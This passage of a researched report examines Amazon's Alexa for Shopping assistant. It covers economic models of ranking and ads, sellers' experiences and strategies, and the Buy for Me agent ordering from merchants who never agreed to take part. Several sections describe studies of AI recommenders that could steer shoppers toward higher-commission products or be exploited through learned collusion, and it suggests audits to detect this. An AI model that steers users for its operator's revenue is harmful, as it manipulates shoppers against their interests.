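With the assistant, such a joint gain is possible only if the platform hosts A and B, A's quality is more than about three times C's, and B is fairly close to C. With the agent, it is possible only when the comparison is with hosting A and C without AI, and only if B is good enough to help shoppers but not so good that it takes away A's advantage. For some combinations of quality and distortion, the assistant model has no equilibrium with fixed prices, so it makes no prediction.

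If the platform can choose freely, it prefers to host A and C without AI, and A and B when an AI agent is available. In the table, that change cuts hosted sales from $184 to $166 per shopper. In the model, the platform can't choose whether AI is available, but Amazon's fear of losing shoppers to outside chatbots would be one reason to accept a lower profit.

### What the model leaves out at Amazon

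The model does not include advertising. In the model, a seller can enter the shortlist only by offering a better combination of quality and price, but Amazon also sells ad placements in conversations. Advertising costs could push prices up or keep some sellers out, and the advertised product could change how shoppers see the products beside it.

The AI in the model also makes no mistakes and knows exactly how much each shopper values quality. Amazon's assistant has to guess, and testers have seen it misread simple requests. If it guessed a shopper's budget wrong, it could show her the wrong pair before salience had any effect.

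Amazon also has hundreds of competing coffee grinders, while the model has only three products. If one middle-priced seller stopped competing for customers who want to pay less, another could take its place, so the price increases would be harder to sustain. Amazon's shoppers could already compare far more than two products before May 2026. The AI-generated answers often name more than two, and Long, Sun and colleagues found in an experiment at Alibaba that the number of products recommended affects whether people buy.

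The model's most important assumption is that the assistant ranks products by the shopper's interest and ignores the platform's revenue. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether that is true of Alexa for Shopping.

### If the platform steers shoppers toward higher commissions

*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) describes a platform that earns more from one of two products. The shopper is familiar with the less profitable product but not with the other, which may suit her better or worse. The platform knows whether the new product suits her better, and it chooses which product she sees first. Some shoppers always buy the first product they see, and others look at the second if they have enough reason to.

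If the platform keeps its ordering rule secret, it earns the most in an equilibrium where it puts the profitable product first for everyone, so shoppers can learn nothing from the order. In some other equilibria, shoppers treat first place as a bad sign, and the platform earns less.

An example with invented numbers shows that publishing the rule can help both sides. Out of every 100 shoppers, 30 value a new coffee grinder at 1 and the other 70 value it at 0, while everyone values a familiar grinder at 0.6. A quarter of shoppers always buy the first grinder they see. The rest can look at the second at a cost of 0.2, and half of those who look at the new grinder can tell whether it suits them.

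If the rule is secret, all 100 shoppers see the new grinder first and about 36 buy it. If the rule is published, the platform does best by showing the grinder first to the 30 shoppers it suits and to 45 of the others. A shopper who sees it first then has a 40% chance of a good match, which is just enough to stop an undecided shopper from looking further. Sales rise to about 58, and the average shopper's payoff, after the cost of looking, rises from 0.44 to 0.52.

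The result changes when the new grinder suits very few people. The platform's best published rule can then put it first only for shoppers it doesn't suit. Shoppers who see the familiar grinder first take that as a hint to keep looking, and often end up with the new one. Some shoppers who always buy the first product are worse off than they would be under a secret rule.

An AI answer contains a written recommendation as well as an order of products. Boleslavsky and colleagues find that if a platform's published rule covers recommendations separate from the product order, the platform goes back to always putting the profitable product first. Shoppers end up no better off than under the platform's preferred secret rule. A law requiring Amazon to explain its assistant's recommendations might therefore do little for shoppers if Amazon could still order the products as it liked.

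To test for steering, auditors could find products that suit a stated need about equally well and check whether those that earn Amazon more come first. Auditors would need sellers to share their fees and advertising costs. *TourMart* (2026) presents a method for testing AI travel agents by comparing commission-driven messages with factual ones. The commission-driven messages raised simulated travelers' acceptance rate by up to 10.5 percentage points with one language model playing the traveler and 7.7 points with another.

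Steering could also develop without anyone planning it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a market in which sellers who bid more get the positions that an AI agent happens to favor. The platform's ranking software and the sellers each learn from the results that this is profitable, without having to agree on it or understand why it works. An experiment could test the theory by shuffling the products before the AI reads them. If the theory is right, high bidders should then lose sales and have less reason to pay for those positions.

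Shoppers' ability to check recommendations has the opposite effect. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models a recommender that cannot commit to a policy in advance and shoppers who can check its advice with some effort. As long as its recommendations depend on quality at all, the recommender earns exactly as much as it would by being truthful, however much effort checking takes. But shoppers in the model correctly anticipate how the recommender behaves, and Amazon gives its customers little information to help them do that. One test would be to make checking easier, for example by putting independent reviews beside an answer, and see whether the assistant's recommendations changed over time.

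### If advertisers bid for a place in the answer

In a conversation, unlike an ordinary search, a platform can choose when to show an ad. In *Ads in Conversations* (2024), the platform learns more about which ads fit as the chat goes on, but it may lose bidders while it waits. If a parent types "I need a lamp", many sellers might bid. Once the parent mentions a toddler and asks for a lamp that clamps to the wall, perhaps only one seller has anything suitable.

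In a second-price auction, a single remaining bidder could pay very little, so the platform shows an ad early, while several sellers are still competing. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so losing the runner-up matters less and the platform waits for a better match. The FTC alleges that Amazon's advertisers often pay their full bids. If so, Amazon may have more reason to wait than it would in the second-price auction it describes.

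Auditors could test this by recording the conversation turn at which each ad appears and how closely the ad matches the request. Early, loosely matched ads would be consistent with the model's second-price case, while later, more precise ads would be consistent with its first-price case. The evidence would be indirect, because Amazon might also delay ads to avoid annoying people.

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) considers whether an ad should appear at all. It describes an auction for each segment of an answer that counts the value of unpaid content as well as that of the ads. A reserve price excludes ads that don't increase the total value. In simplified terms, if an unpaid lamp is worth $5 more to the parent than the advertised one, the ad can replace it only if the ad is worth more than $5 to its seller.

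That is a proposal for a good auction, not a prediction that Amazon will use one, but auditors can look for signs of it. Under this design, some answers would contain no ads even when advertisers had bid, especially when a strong unpaid match was available. If a poorly matched lamp got into such answers after its advertiser raised the bid modestly, Amazon would probably be using a different rule.

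Competition may also limit the number of ads. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a service that can put ads in its answers or keep them ad-free to win subscribers. The service does best by showing an ad only when the immediate payoff is greater than the long-term value of an ad-free answer. When it has rivals, it does better with fewer ads, because users can leave.

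Amazon's assistant is free, so the long-term value would have to come from repeat shopping or Prime memberships instead. With that change, the model suggests that if outside agents could shop freely on Amazon, the share of Alexa for Shopping's answers that contain ads should fall, particularly for the kinds of products people most often buy through those agents. Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta could make it possible to test this prediction.

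## What third-party sellers report and what they can do

Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of sellers about Amazon's new search bar. A useful one would ask a random sample of sellers for their traffic, organic ranks, advertising costs and sales before and after May 2026. Most available accounts come from agencies and software companies that make their money advising sellers.

### What sellers have noticed since May

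Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, published after Prime Day in June, reported that sellers had "little to no data" on how much traffic they got from Alexa for Shopping or outside chatbots. Laura Meyer, who runs the Amazon agency Envision Horizons, didn't know how many visits AI had brought her clients during Prime Day. Will Haire, co-founder of the agency BellaVix, had begun to see longer searches in his Amazon reports, such as "best coffee maker under $100" instead of "best coffee maker". He thought chatbots might be getting people used to longer requests, but that is hard to prove.

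Neither of them gave figures for organic visibility, advertising costs or sales. Both sell services to brands, and Meyer's agency had just released a tool for tracking how products appear in AI answers. That gives them a reason to make confident claims about AI, so their uncertainty is more believable.

The largest traffic figure comes from the data company Similarweb, which found that views of Amazon product pages that came from the assistant grew about sixfold on US desktop computers between June 2025 and May 2026, according to *Pet Brands Must Win Amazon AI Discovery*, a blog post by the marketing agency Netpeak. Similarweb gave the growth as an index, not as a number of views, so a typical product could have gone from 5 such views a month to 30, or from 500 to 3,000. Almost all of that period came before the search bar launch. EcomCrew, a site that teaches people to sell online, warned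 that growth in the assistant's use may not raise a particular seller's sales.

### An espresso machine in twentieth place

Suppose a small company's espresso machine ranks twentieth among the organic listings for "espresso machine". A shopper who searches for that term can scroll down to it, but one who asks the assistant to compare espresso machines may see only the few it picks.

In Autopilotbrand.com's test, a product on the results page but outside the top ten had only about a 3% chance of appearing in the matching answer, far less than one in the top ten. These figures don't support the conclusion Waters (2026) drew from the test in *Does Alexa for Shopping care about organic search rankings?*, that a low rank won't hurt a product's chances. Even if the gap comes from sales and reviews rather than rank itself, a small company probably lacks those too.

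If the espresso machine is typical, it would appear in about 30 of every 1,000 answers. Those answers could be spread among shoppers with particular needs, such as a machine that fits a narrow counter. But if everyone who asks the same question gets the same products, the machine will appear in every answer to some questions and none to others.

### What the company can see

Sellers run their Amazon businesses through a website called Seller Central. When Alexa for Shopping launched, merchants couldn't see how the assistant's model scored their products, according to Business2Community. Amazon doesn't appear to have added a report of unpaid appearances in AI answers since then. Amazon can see which sponsored prompts shoppers have clicked. The search reports that Haire described show what people typed, but not whether they got an AI answer or which products it named.

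Other companies are selling data to fill the gap. Pangolinfo's *Amazon Alexa for Shopping* advertises what the company calls the first Alexa data API, a way for software to collect data about the assistant. A small company could instead type questions into an account and record the results, but it would need to ask many questions. If the result it was looking for had a 3% chance of appearing each time, it would find nothing more than half the time after asking 20 different questions. After about 100, finding nothing would be unusual.

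Amazon offers sellers their own AI tool, Seller Assistant, which it expanded in September 2026. It now stores a seller's pricing patterns, stock cycles and goals, and can track stock levels and competitors' prices while the seller is logged off, according to Westmoreland's *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (2026). It can also suggest changes to a listing and give reasons for them. Sellers can use it inside Anthropic's Claude, according to Bishop's *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (2026).

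Westmoreland, an Amazon vice president, wrote that sellers accept the tool's recommendations more than 90% of the time. Rijo (2026) noted in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* that Amazon's post gave no method for its user numbers. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the advice helped, since a seller might accept ten reminders to restock and gain nothing from the one suggestion to change a price. In Westmoreland's example, the tool uses information about a competitor to suggest an opportunity to advertise. The suggestion may be sensible, but Amazon earns money if the seller follows it.

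### What might get the machine into an answer

Amazon has not explained how the assistant chooses products, so the evidence on what a seller should change is indirect.

**Fuller product data** is probably the best place to start. Amazon's search engineers wrote in 2024 that their system matches the attributes in a query to those of products. If the listing doesn't mention that the espresso machine is only 5.5 inches wide, the software is less likely to suggest it to someone with a narrow counter. In the experiment on another shopping platform, AI-written text helped products with very short descriptions but barely helped those with longer ones. In the mock store, rewriting a description usually made no clear difference. The company should therefore add missing facts before working on style.

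Amazon seems to think that better product data increases sales. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores* quotes Seller Labs' summary of leaked documents about an Amazon project called Starfish. According to the summary, Starfish collects product data from 200,000 brand websites, fills gaps in Amazon's listings, and rewrites titles and descriptions. Amazon projected that Starfish would add $7.5 billion to the value of goods sold in 2025. The espresso company therefore has a reason to check whether its own listing text has changed.

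**Answers to customer questions** were among the material Rufus searched when writing its replies. If someone asks whether the machine works with paper pods, the assistant can use an accurate answer from the product page. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether answering questions gets a product named more often, but it takes only a few minutes.

Amazon also says the assistant uses **reviews**, and in the mock store even a slightly higher rating made AI models more likely to choose a product. It is less clear how the espresso company should raise its rating, but if a leaking seal causes most of its two-star reviews, a better seal would help more than any change to the listing text.

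**Price** matters most when the shopper has set a limit. At $305, the machine could miss every request for one "under $300", and a $6 cut would fix that. A large cut is harder to justify. Suppose the company makes $80 on each machine at $299. If it cuts the price by another 10%, to about $269, it makes about $50 on each and has to sell 60% more machines to earn the same profit. In the mock store, a 10% cut raised a product's chance of selection by only about 16% to 23%.

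Amazon can already show a seller's existing ads in conversations with Alexa for Shopping, but Autopilotbrand.com's test found little sign that search ads lead to unpaid recommendations. Sellers should avoid bidding more than a click is worth to them, because the FTC alleges that advertisers often pay their full bids.

Sellers will be able to manage their Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales from their Amazon dashboards, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon will let sellers manage Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales*. But this also gives Amazon more data about what they sell on other sites, as Morton (2026) noted in *Amazon Opens Seller Central To eBay, Shopify, TikTok & Walmart*.

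Selling the espresso machine through other stores could also make it easier for outside chatbots to find. In a Similarweb study of people buying MacBooks from five retailers, reported by Modern Retail, only about 2% of traffic came directly from AI, but about 29% of buyers had discussed something relevant with a chatbot in the half hour before they bought. Many of them may have already decided on a MacBook, so the chatbot didn't necessarily change what they bought. Sales of an espresso machine from an unknown brand might depend more on chatbots mentioning it.

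### What consultants advise

EcomCrew's *Amazon’s AI Recommends Products Your Search Rank Can’t Reach* tells sellers to describe how people use their products, fill in every attribute and look for reviews that answer common questions. It also suggests reading the last 90 days of search terms from ad reports and picking out those longer than four words. The newsletter SellerBites recommends bullet points that complete the sentence "this is perfect if you…". It also tells sellers to get plenty of recent reviews for their top products and to check whether a listing answers three to five questions shoppers might ask. Tinuiti tells brands to adapt their content for shoppers who ask questions in ordinary language. Meyer recommends keeping product data accurate and the same everywhere, and not describing a product as better than it is.

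Most of this takes little work, and some of it would help human readers anyway. But EcomCrew bases its advice on Autopilotbrand.com's test, which compared the assistant's picks with search results without changing any listings, so it can't show that richer descriptions work. The espresso company could run a small test by asking the assistant a set of questions about narrow machines, adding the width to its listing, and asking the same questions a few weeks later. Including some questions unrelated to width would help show whether Amazon had changed the assistant in the meantime.

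### Whether AI answers favor small brands

The optimistic case is that the assistant can help less popular products reach the shoppers they suit. A narrow espresso machine may rank twentieth in Amazon's ordinary search because most people don't care about width and it sells fewer units than a bigger machine, but the assistant can take width into account for a shopper who does care. Many of the recommendations in Autopilotbrand.com's test weren't on the visible results page, and rewriting searches with AI helped less popular products on another platform. EcomCrew compares the assistant with Amazon's early search results, where a small product could appear above a category leader before advertising filled the page.

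An AI answer has room for only a few products, perhaps five by one rough estimate. Established brands have more reviews for the assistant to read and are more likely to have appeared in the magazines that Rufus drew on. Business2Community adds that small sellers can't personalize recommendations at this scale because only Amazon can gather enough shopping histories.

Both arguments could be right about different questions. Suppose 1,000 shoppers ask for the best espresso machine and 20 ask for one that fits a six-inch gap. If the small company's machine appears in 3% of the general answers and half of the specific ones, it appears 30 times for the general question and 10 times for the specific one. The 10 shoppers with a six-inch gap are much more likely to buy. A company like this would do better to aim for them than for the 1,000, but it would need many more shoppers with such specific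 needs to support its business.

### Shop Direct and Buy for Me

The espresso company also competes with outside businesses whose products Amazon shows through Shop Direct. A shopper who taps the "Shop Direct" button goes to the merchant's own website. If the shopper taps "Buy for Me" instead, Amazon's AI agent places the order on that website using the shopper's name, address and encrypted payment details. The merchant ships the product and handles returns.

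Buy for Me grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than 500,000 by November 2025, according to PPC Land. By March 2026, Amazon put the number at tens of millions, out of more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants in Shop Direct as a whole. In the same announcement, Amazon opened the program to product feeds, which merchants use to send in their catalogs, so most of the products were probably listed before their sellers could send feeds.

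Amazon didn't charge a commission on these sales as of March, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales*. Leaving Amazon's marketplace and returning through Shop Direct might therefore appeal to the espresso company, but it would be risky. The program covers products that aren't already for sale in Amazon's store, so the company would have to give up its twentieth place first. It could instead try Shop Direct with a different model that it sells only on its own website.

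### Merchants who never agreed to take part

In late December 2025, Angie Chua, owner of the stationery company Bobo Design Studio, noticed odd orders from an email address ending in buyforme.amazon. Her products were on Amazon, though she had avoided the company since 2016 and had never signed up. Some orders were for products she had discontinued or run out of, and one of her vinyl stickers appeared with a photograph of pants. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) describes her experience and that of four other merchants.

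Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing company, found her catalog of 4,000 products on Amazon. One of her suppliers, which doesn't allow its products on Amazon, asked her why they had appeared. Sammy Gorin, an artist who sells paper goods, used Buy for Me to order a product from the password-protected part of her website, where shops buy at wholesale prices. If ordinary customers could do the same, they might pay less than her retailers charge and avoid sales tax that she could then owe. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Hitchcock Paper, a stationery supplier in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell.

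It isn't clear how common these problems were. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, a tiny fraction of the 400,000 merchants. Only people who had heard about the survey and felt strongly enough would have answered, but many other merchants may not have known they were in the program. Some merchants were happy to be included. Ecommerce Badassery's *Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs* describes one who received 38 orders between October and January, all accurate, and initially planned to stay.

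Amazon replied that it was testing the programs to help customers find products it didn't sell and to bring businesses new customers. It said the feedback had been positive and that it promptly removed anyone who asked by email. It also told EcommerceBytes that it confirms that items are in stock, checks prices and doesn't generate AI images of a brand's products. Chua's out-of-stock orders are hard to reconcile with the stock checks, unless they sometimes ran late.

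The reply doesn't address the main complaint, which was about consent. Merchants can't opt out of a program they don't know about, and leaving Buy for Me apparently meant leaving Shop Direct too. Amazon has also told AI companies that their shopping agents should respect a store's decision about whether to take part. By that standard, it should have asked Chua first. Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that the approach was "very unlike Amazon", which normally requires brands to apply, be invited or create their own listings.

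Some merchants also worried about what Amazon would do with the information. In its answers for merchants, Amazon says it doesn't track what people do on a merchant's website after they follow a Shop Direct link. It also says it prohibits using Buy for Me transaction data to make stocking or pricing decisions for its own store. The passage EcommerceBytes quotes doesn't mention advertising, one of the uses critics had raised.

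In November 2026 Amazon opened the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace, a free website where merchants can more easily manage US customers' access to their products. Merchants can connect their catalogs and see which products are live, according to *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026). A feed with current stock should prevent many orders for discontinued stickers. Merchants who haven't heard of the program still have to find their listings themselves. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard* suggests searching for the brand in Amazon's app and checking again after asking for removal.
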